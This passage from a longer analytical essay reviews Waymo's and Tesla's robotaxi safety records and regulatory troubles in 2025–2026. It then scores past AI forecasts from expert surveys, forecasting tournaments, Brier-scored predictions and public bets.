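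The update did not fully work. NHTSA began reviewing it in November 2026 because most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has had no citations for such violations since March.

Waymo also had trouble with roadworks. It stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after several entered construction zones. In November, after Waymo had returned to freeways, three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways on November 11, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The Los Angeles Times'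 *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states, although the newspaper's own analysis found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

Waymo issued two more recalls on November 19, covering all 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer until something briefly blocked its view (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). A human driver would normally assume the officer was still there. In May, Waymo had paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

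None of this contradicts the injury figures. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the freeway closures, and its comparison leaves out freeways. But a crash rate is a narrow measure of driving. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) points out that it leaves out cars that block an ambulance or stop in a bike lane. It also leaves out driving past a stopped school bus when no child is crossing, which would make a learner fail the driving test.

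There is no good human baseline for these offences. Federal investigators examining one school-bus violation in Austin found that six vehicles had passed the stopped bus, and only one was a Waymo. Without knowing how often human drivers do this per million miles, nobody can say whether Waymo does it more or less often than they do.

### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. Its record without one starts on January 22, 2026. By October 18 it had driven 3.1 million such miles, just over a hundredth of Waymo's total, and it reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* also gives Tesla's estimates of what human drivers would have caused over that distance:

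| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Chance that they would have had none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes with an injury | 9.1 | about 0.01% |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 4.1 | about 2% |
| Collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | about 59% |

If the estimates are right, the first two zeros are unlikely to be luck, while the third means almost nothing. But Tesla's injury count includes only crashes in which its car made the first contact. It leaves out a crash that Waymo's method would count, in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital. A fleet as safe as Waymo's would average about two injury crashes over 3.1 million miles, so Tesla's record is too short to show whether its cars are safer or more dangerous than Waymo's.

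On December 2 Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the total may include supervised driving. That seems likely, since the driverless fleet would have reached only about 6.5 million miles at its October pace.

Tesla's 43 available federal crash reports describe mostly minor bumps. The median speed before a crash was 1 mile an hour and the highest was 29, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. TechSpot's earlier comparison therefore does little to show that Tesla's robotaxis crash more often than people, because it compared Tesla's reports, which include very light contacts, with a national estimate of one human crash per 200,000 miles.

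Regulators have not reached a conclusion about Tesla either. When the company introduced the Cybercab, a robotaxi without pedals or a steering wheel, NHTSA (2026) opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the vehicle met federal safety standards. In October, NHTSA (2026) took up a petition, based on three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The agency has not decided whether to investigate.

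### Service areas, remote helpers and company data

One objection to these records is that the companies chose easy places to drive. Waymo's five areas get almost no snow, and for most of its history the company stayed off freeways, where 22 percent of police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo replies that it compares its cars with people driving on the same kinds of street in the same places. That makes the comparison fairer, but not completely fair, because the human figures include people who drove on days when Waymo had paused its service. The record also covers a narrow range of conditions. It shows that the cars are safer than average drivers on city streets in those five areas, but not how they would do in a Minnesota winter.

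Critics also object that people still help with the driving. When a Waymo car is unsure, it can send a question to a remote worker. In the Austin case, the car stopped for the bus, sent a question about whether the bus's signals were active, and drove on after a worker in Michigan wrongly answered no (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reports that Waymo told a US senator that its staff only advise and that the software can reject their advice. Tesla's remote staff can take over the driving, and five Tesla crashes happened after they did.

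This objection hardly affects the safety figures, since passengers get the car and its helpers together, and the crash rate includes the helpers' mistakes. But it matters a great deal for claims about machine ability, because remote help, like the harness in a game benchmark, contributes to the score in just the unusual situations that are supposed to require understanding. Readers can judge how much it contributes only if companies publish how often their cars receive remote help, and Tesla does not disclose how often its staff step in.

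The third objection is that the companies hold the data. Waymo publishes the identifying number of each crash report, so outsiders can check its crash counts, but the mileage comes from Waymo, and the IIHS researchers had to rely on it. To hide an injury rate as bad as the human one, Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than fivefold, which is hard to believe. Tesla gives outsiders less to check. It has withheld the descriptions of some crashes as confidential, and Senator Markey's office has questioned, in a letter, Tesla's claims that a car using its supervised system is "10x safer" than a human-driven one. Tesla compares that system with a national average instead of with drivers on the same roads.

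A more specific worry is that driverless cars often have nobody inside to hurt. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys are also down by 82 percent. Empty seats therefore cannot explain most of its lead.

### Whether driving measures general intelligence

Waymo's cars drive safely in cities but can do nothing else. A strong version of Melanie Mitchell's view about common sense, that driving safely in a city requires broad human-like understanding, therefore now looks wrong.

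They got there with detailed maps, with cameras, lasers and radar that look in every direction at once, and with a huge amount of practice. At a typical American's 13,500 miles a year, 271.3 million miles is about 20,000 years of driving, before counting simulation. A teenager learns in a few dozen hours. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, Waymo's result is much less impressive than its crash rate. (The line between specialised and general systems is less sharp than it was. In 2024, Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's general-purpose model Gemini.)

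A weaker version of Mitchell's view holds up better. In the school-bus error, the software applied a sensible rule without any grasp of why a school bus stops. Someone who knows that children may be crossing would not think of driving past as a courtesy. Floods, closed ramps and an officer hidden from view, which also require a driver to work out what a scene means, all caused trouble within about a year.

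Supporters of specialised systems can reply that Waymo fixes such problems one at a time, and that people also make mistakes in odd situations. Their argument depends on these failures becoming rarer with every million miles. Mitchell's side would expect new kinds of failure to keep appearing as the cars reach new places. The crash record can't settle this because it mostly reflects ordinary traffic. Counts of traffic violations and requests for help per million miles, especially in the first months in a new city, would be much better evidence.

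Brooks's view that a self-driving car does not need human-level general intelligence best fits the record. A more useful test of general intelligence would be to give a general-purpose model the few dozen hours of lessons a teenager gets, then have it drive in a town it had never seen, without a prepared map or remote help. Passing would be better evidence than another 100 million miles driven by Waymo's cars.

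## Surveys of researchers and forecasting tournaments, scored against events

In a 2016 survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave machines a 50% chance of driving trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2026. Respondents also forecast when AI would win at StarCraft, Go, Atari games and Angry Birds, and most of those dates have passed. Since then, forecasting tournaments have collected predictions about benchmark scores and driverless taxis, and some of these can now be checked too.

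### How to score a forecast

Nobody can score the forecast "AI will soon master StarCraft", because it has no probability, no date and no criteria for mastery. A usable version would give a 50 percent chance that, by the end of 2021, a program wins at least half its games against the best StarCraft II players.

Resolution criteria often need more detail than their writers expect. For example, Good Judgment Open asked forecasters how many US metropolitan areas Waymo One, Waymo's taxi service, would be operating in at the end of 2025. In November the organisers added a note that San Jose was not part of San Francisco, because official statistics treat them as separate areas. The crowd's final forecast gave 83 percent to the correct answer, six or seven areas, though little uncertainty usually remains by the time of a final forecast.

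The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose someone makes three forecasts for the coming year:

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
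| A program beats the national checkers champion | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A robot wins a laundry-folding contest | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| A model finishes a newly released video game | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |

The Brier score is 0.49 ÷ 3, or about 0.16. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33.

Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so a Brier score means little without something to compare it with.

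Forecasters can give a date instead of a probability. "An even chance within ten years" means a 50 percent probability that the event will happen by then. If such forecasts are good, then over many events about half should happen before the forecast date and half after.

### The 2016 survey

The truck forecast comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran with three colleagues. They wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352, about one in five, replied.

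Most of the game forecasts were for tasks in a set of 32 narrow tasks, and each researcher saw four chosen at random. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. Half the researchers gave the number of years until a task had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years.

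| Task | Even chance, first group | Chance within ten years, second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3 years (2019) | 70% |
| Beat the best players on new levels of Angry Birds | 4 years (2020) | 90% |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, using video of the screen | 5 years (2021) | 70% |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | 5 years (2021) | 40% |
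| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 8.5 years (about 2025) | 10% |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 10 years (2026) | 50% |
| Play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a novice, after less than 10 minutes of play | 10 years (2026) | 25% |
| Drive trucks better and more cheaply than people | 10 years (2026) | 50% |

The two groups gave similar forecasts for truck driving, which came from a separate set of questions on occupations, and for playing every Atari game. They disagreed sharply about when a program could defeat the best Go players after only as much practice as a human gets. One group gave this a 50 percent chance within 8.5 years, while the other gave it only a 10 percent chance within ten. The task was hard because AlphaGo had probably played about 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had played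 perhaps 50,000 in his lifetime. With 352 people answering four questions each, every figure for a narrow task comes from only about 22 people, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

### Two scorings of the same survey

Levermore (2023) scored the 32 narrow tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a task as feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year, so Levermore used the chances researchers had given of feasibility within five and a half years. If they gave 10 percent for three years and 50 percent for ten, Levermore rounded down to 10 percent instead of estimating a value in between.

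Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, while the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 or 0.27 (the post gives both figures) if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well.

That seems slightly generous. Someone who gave every task a 10 percent chance would have scored 0.26, and someone who gave every task 31 percent would have matched the researchers' 0.21. Nobody could have known in 2016 that AI would manage 31 percent of the tasks, but the researchers could judge each task separately. Levermore tested those separate judgements by randomly shuffling the forecasts among the tasks, which gave 0.31. But this was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles, with the same rounding,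 is about 0.27. The researchers therefore had some idea of which tasks would come first, though less than the 0.31 suggests.

About 70 percent of the total penalty came from six tasks that AI achieved after forecasts gave them a 10 percent chance. They included transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions. Levermore noted that AI had advanced faster than expected at text and coding, but more slowly at games and robotics.

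Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, credits ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, with achieving five of the survey's tasks at once. Three of them had forecasts of 10 percent. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months later, after Levermore's scoring, the researchers' Brier score would have been about 0.14 instead of 0.21. The 32 tasks were far from independent, so a single product could change the score that much.

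Alexander scored the same survey using the dates by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of achieving each task. AI achieved six tasks earlier than forecast, and six were achieved later or were overdue, about the even split expected from well-calibrated forecasts.

### Atari and Angry Birds

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 standard Atari games. The median researcher in 2016 had given this only a 10 percent chance of being feasible by 2021. The wording of the task supports counting it as achieved. The task specified professional game testers, and the baseline for at least 49 of the games came from them. It set no limit on practice, so Agent57's heavy training did not disqualify the result. Researchers had picked 50 of the 57 games more or less at random from a longer list, so a similar program could probably have learned the others.

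Levermore and Alexander nevertheless both marked the task as not achieved. Alexander's list describes the task as beating the best human players, which is much harder than beating game testers. A strict judge could also point out that Agent57 played only 57 of the hundreds of Atari games.

Counting the Atari task as achieved would raise the researchers' Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24. Also counting the task of writing a good high-school history essay, as Alexander did, would raise it to 0.26. Judging StarCraft or Angry Birds differently would not change the score, because the forecast for each was 50 percent, which scores 0.25 whether or not the task was achieved.

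The researchers most clearly overestimated AI on Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down block towers with a catapult. They gave AI a 90 percent chance of beating the best players within six years, but it had not done so by 2023. Alexander found no other task that AI had failed to master by the date for which the researchers gave it a 90 percent chance. Researchers surveyed in 2022 again expected AI to master Angry Birds before any other task, with an even chance of doing so by 2024.

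The game may have been easier than this suggests. The forecasts concerned what a leading laboratory could do if it tried, but Levermore could count only what someone had publicly done. A task that no leading laboratory attempts can therefore look unachieved for years after it becomes feasible.

### Tasks still open in 2023

The largest error so far is in mathematics. In 2016 the researchers gave AI an even chance of matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition by 2051, and of routinely proving theorems worthy of top journals by 2066. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a similar contest for school students, in July 2025. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) noted that AI could solve important open problems by August 2026. The 2066 task also requires the AI to choose which theorems to prove, so a strict judge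 might not consider it achieved yet, but the forecast already looks decades too late.

AI systems have partly achieved the survey's task of learning a random new game. GPT-6 Astra met a novice's standard on the short puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, but the survey specified a randomly selected computer game, including difficult ones, and most computer games run in real time.

The best-known programs for StarCraft, Go and Atari games don't meet the survey's conditions for the other open tasks. AlphaStar was an elite player but couldn't match the very best, and AlphaZero and MEME, the successor to Agent57, needed far more practice than the survey allowed.

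Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous Vehicle Market Forecast to Grow Ridesharing Presence* counted "just a handful" of driverless trucks in commercial use. The report is somewhat out of date, since it put the number of US robotaxis at just over 1,500 and Waymo alone now has nearly three times as many. The survey asked about feasibility, so the small number of trucks does not prove the researchers wrong. But there is little evidence that machines can do the whole job better and more cheaply than people, as the 2016 forecast required.

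### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports two later rounds of the survey, with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Both rounds kept all the old tasks, including some that AI had already achieved.

The researchers surveyed in 2022 forecast poorly. In 2019 a program called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players, including a World Series champion, and three judges agreed that it met the survey's poker task. The researchers still gave 2027 as the year by which AI would have an even chance of achieving that task. ChatGPT achieved five other tasks about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with what happened.

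Alexander suggests that many researchers gave whatever delay sounded reasonable. Someone who thinks a problem is hard but not hopeless might say "six years" in any year. If AI solves the problem in 2022, that answer looks prescient if given in 2016 and foolish if given in 2022. The forecast dates partly fit this explanation. Their median movement between 2016 and 2022 was three years, whereas they would have moved six years if researchers had always given the same delay and not at all if researchers had stuck to fixed dates.

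On this view, the 2016 group's good results were partly luck. But the researchers surveyed in 2022 may also have been confused because the list included tasks that AI had already done. That confusion would not explain their errors on the tasks that ChatGPT achieved just after the survey.

In the 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. This 13-year shift was the largest change between the two surveys, and the date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks moved earlier by an average of one year between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers, so the wider sample probably does not explain the shift.

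One year of progress, including the release of ChatGPT, changed researchers' views of the distant future far more than their views of particular tasks. They may have learned something about how general AI systems were becoming, or their distant forecasts may never have been much more than guesses.

### How wording changes the answer

Some researchers estimated when machines would outdo people at every task, while others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. In 2023 the dates were 2047 and 2116, although they should be close because an occupation consists of tasks. The 2016 survey had a similar gap. The median researcher gave a 10 percent chance for all tasks within the next 20 years and a 0.01 percent chance for all occupations.

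The difference between the two groups' answers may have causes other than wording. Grace and colleagues told only the researchers who answered about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who answered about occupations had first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's whole job may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind.

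Forecasts also depended on whether researchers were asked for a date or a probability. In 2023, those who gave dates put an even chance of AI surpassing humans at all tasks 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years, twice as long. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups to produce the 2047 date, so that date alone doesn't show how much the form of the question mattered.

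### Forecasts of 2025

Forecasts for the following year are easier to check. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict how AI would do by the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Most had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
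| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, one was 7 percentage points too high, and two were 13 and 20 points too low. This is a good record for scores that were changing so quickly, and much better than a forecast of no change would have achieved. But the five results count for less than five independent ones would, because models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others.

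The results also depended on which models had been tested. The RE-Bench score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven problems, and newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. After Epoch AI wrote its analysis, the OSWorld result rose from 66.3 to 72.6 percent, which doubled the forecast error.

The forecasters were much less accurate about revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months out of date, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

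The median forecaster predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. Skill at predicting benchmark scores evidently did not carry over to predicting how AI would affect business or public opinion, even one year ahead.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second round, which closed to new forecasts in January 2026. The round covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion through the end of 2026, so final scores won't be possible until 2027.

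### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and panel

Forecasters in AI Digest's survey chose to take part, and many already expected fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute instead recruited 169 people for its 2022 tournament, including specialists in each subject and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Superforecasters and specialists both badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did. Those forecasts earned Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. Across that question and three academic benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes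 an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists gave them 24.6 percent.

The forecasters expected faster progress than occurred in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that continued the existing trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the formula. Many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly or events that were unlikely, which such a formula tends to predict well.

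The institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel started in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

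An error of almost five years is large, but the score came from very few problems. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous best models had solved one each. Five out of 15 is consistent with a true success rate from about 12 to 62 percent. The forecast was also about the best score on any set, so a lucky result on one set would count even if models did worse on the next. The median expert was probably too pessimistic, but this result alone is not enough to tell by how much.

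A forecast from spring 2026 had the same problem even sooner. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected this length to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

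The panel has also had trouble with the wording of a question that described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The experts predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the closest to reality, and their average answer for the rapid one was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would give the same answer, even if they thought that scenario had almost no chance of being the most popular choice. The institute corrected its report after readers objected. titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that many experts probably misread the question as well, in which case correcting the report cannot recover what they meant.

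Strict criteria can also mislead by making a forecast depend more on procedure than on AI's ability. The panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel's research, gave 2 percent for 2027 but 40 percent for 2030. The gap comes mainly from a rule of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. The institute waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution, so a correct proof published in late 2026 could not count until late 2028. Mayland's 2 percent was therefore mostly a forecast about the waiting period.

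### Forecasts of driverless taxi rides

The panel's question on self-driving is about the share of US ride-hailing trips taken in cars that need no human driver within their service area, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. This measure avoids arguments about whether a car drives as well as a person. The share was 0.27 percent at the end of 2024.

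| Forecaster | 2027 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median expert | 7.3% | 20% |
| Median member of the public | – | 12% |
| Dan Mayland | 2.2% | 17.3% |

Mayland doubled the share every year, which takes it from 0.27 to 2.2 after three years and 17.3 after six. The experts' 2027 figure requires the share to triple every year, but reaching their 2030 figure from there requires growth of only about 40 percent a year. New technologies usually spread slowly at first and then speed up, and Mayland thought that driverless taxis were only just reaching the fast stage. The experts' 2027 figure therefore looks high compared with their 2030 figure, although growth could slow down like that if, for example, companies ran out of easy cities.

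Neither date has arrived, so nobody can score these forecasts yet. Other self-driving forecasts have tended to slip. McKinsey's *Where to next?* found that industry experts had pushed back their expected dates for most uses of self-driving by one to two years since its 2023 survey. Forecasters have thus recently underestimated the pace of progress on benchmarks and overestimated it for self-driving cars. A software company can release a better model to everyone at once, while a taxi company has to build vehicles and win approval city by city. Mayland gave this difference as a reason for expecting less by 2027 than the other experts did.

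The share of rides also depends on more than driving ability. A ban, a shortage of cars or a price war could lower it even if the cars drove just as well.

### From near forecasts to distant ones

People score near-term forecasts partly hoping to learn whom to trust about AGI. If the forecasters who expect AGI soon also best predicted the next year's benchmark results, that would be some reason to believe them.

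The records so far give little support for using short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on its 38 resolved questions and forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term questions, because only a few years of results exist and most of the 38 questions were not about AI.

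Two people can also agree about benchmarks and disagree about AGI. Both might predict next year's scores perfectly, while one thinks a model that solves the hardest programming problems will soon be able to run a company and the other thinks running a company depends on abilities no benchmark measures. AI Futures Project notes that its forecasters' success on benchmarks would "naively" suggest that their 2030 date is on track. The qualifier is needed because the benchmarks did not test whether high scores lead to the ability to do every job.

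The distant dates also conflict, and differences in definition cannot explain why. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AGI by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a slightly earlier date, 2047, for AI that does every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, which is a harder standard to meet.

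Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, so the result will depend on what he thinks the term means. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and specialists 9 percent.

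## Public predictions, bets and prediction markets

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, about 29 years after that deadline. People still quote the prediction because it missed by so much, and few remember forecasts that were off by only a year or two, so famous failures are a poor guide to how well people forecast AI in general. Better evidence comes from people who wrote down several forecasts in advance, bet on them, or traded in prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

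### Chess, driverless cars and Go

The chess player David Levy thought forecasts like Simon and Newell's were far too optimistic. In 1968 he bet the AI researcher John McCarthy and others that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, one of the strongest programs of the time. In 1989 the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0. The deadline made the bet a good one, because a claim that no computer would ever beat him would have looked just as wise in 1978 but turned out to be false.

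Forecasts about cars were also too early, while a well-known one about Go was too late:

| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2016 | End of 2017 | Tesla gave no such demonstration in time | Missed |
| Ford: large numbers of taxis without a steering wheel or pedals | 2016 | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 | Abandoned |
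| General Motors: driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2017 | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 | Three years too early for a small service; never reached scale |
| Musk: more than a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Tesla's record without an employee in the car starts in January 2026 | At least five years too early, even for the first car |
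| Rémi Coulom: a program beats a top Go player | 2014 | About 2024 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | About eight years too late |

Tesla is still far from a million robotaxis. By mid-October 2026 its cars had driven 3.1 million miles without an employee on board, or about three miles per car for a fleet of a million. Fortune (2022) cited the missing taxis as a reason to doubt Musk's newer claim that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. The article included an offer to bet against that claim, which nobody can score yet.

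Some forecasts about self-driving cars were further off than others. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, so someone who had predicted a small service in one easy place by 2020 would have been right. Musk and the carmakers had instead promised large fleets or trips across a continent.

Coulom had written Crazy Stone, one of the best Go programs, which in 2014 beat a professional who gave it a four-stone head start. He told Wired that it might take ten years for a program to beat a top player on equal terms, though he added that he disliked making predictions. His estimate was reasonable given how fast Go programs had been improving, but AlphaGo then combined search with neural networks, and progress sped up.

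### Brundage's Atari forecasts

In spring 2016, Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, plotted the best median scores on Atari games, where 100 percent is the human baseline, and extrapolated them using a straight line and an exponential curve. He forecast a median of 190 to 250 percent by the end of the year. In January 2017, he reported that one of two new DeepMind programs had scored near the bottom of this range and the other near the top.

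That forecast succeeded only if one counts programs whose settings researchers adjusted separately for each game. A year later, *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) put the best median for 2016 at about 250 percent with such adjustments and about 150 percent without them, which would have fallen short of the forecast.

For 2017 Brundage attached a probability to each forecast:

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Result |
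| --- | --- | --- |
| Best median Atari score between 300% and 500% | 80% | True (434%) |
| Best median Atari score between 400% and 500% | 60% | True |
| Best mean Atari score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | True |
| A program matches an earlier one's Atari score with 5% of the data | 70% | True |
| Superhuman scores on Labyrinth, a set of 3D tasks | 60% | True |
| No person beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | True |
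| No human-level AI | 95% | True |
| Superhuman score on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False |
| Really impressive transfer of skill between tasks | 70% | False |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False |
| A program using deep learning places in the top three of a StarCraft contest | 60% | False (fourth) |

Brundage calculated a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent. His sum includes a twelfth forecast that he had said he would leave out. Without it, the score is 0.21.

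The three forecasts of Atari scores all came true, partly because researchers used much more computing power. The 434 percent median came from Ape-X, which used far more computing power and practice than earlier programs. The best median with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223 percent. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped judge the results, thought all three forecasts would have failed if computing power had been held equal. Counting them as failures would raise the Brier score to about 0.30, worse than always saying 50 percent. Extending the trend predicted the scores laboratories would achieve with whatever resources they chose to use, but it did not show how much their methods had improved.

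The trend in the median also gave little information about any single game. A program could fail completely at Montezuma's Revenge and still have a high median over 57 games. That game requires a long series of correct moves before the player earns any points, so a program that learns from points has little to learn from. One run of a 2016 program had already passed Brundage's threshold of 120 percent, but other runs of the same program had not. Brundage also blamed this missed forecast on relying too much on a few optimistic experts. By 2020, Agent57 had beaten the ordinary human baseline on the game.

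Brundage overestimated progress in all four of the forecasts he got wrong. He pointed out that this was partly due to how the questions were worded, since a forecast that a score will pass 120 percent can be wrong only if the score is too low.

He also gave a 50 percent chance that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. AlphaStar did so in December 2018, but DeepMind didn't announce it until January 2019. A bet on this prediction would therefore have resolved yes if judged by the date of the win, but no if judged by what was public at the deadline.

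### A bet on seven milestones

In April 2022, a post on the web forum LessWrong gave a more than 30 percent chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. Two researchers, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, thought this was greatly overstated and offered a bet. They would win if no more than one of seven events happened by the deadline. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, give the terms, and Barnett later added a verdict on each item:

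| Condition | Barnett's later verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a broad academic test | The trend pointed above 90% within a few years, and guessing alone gives 25% |
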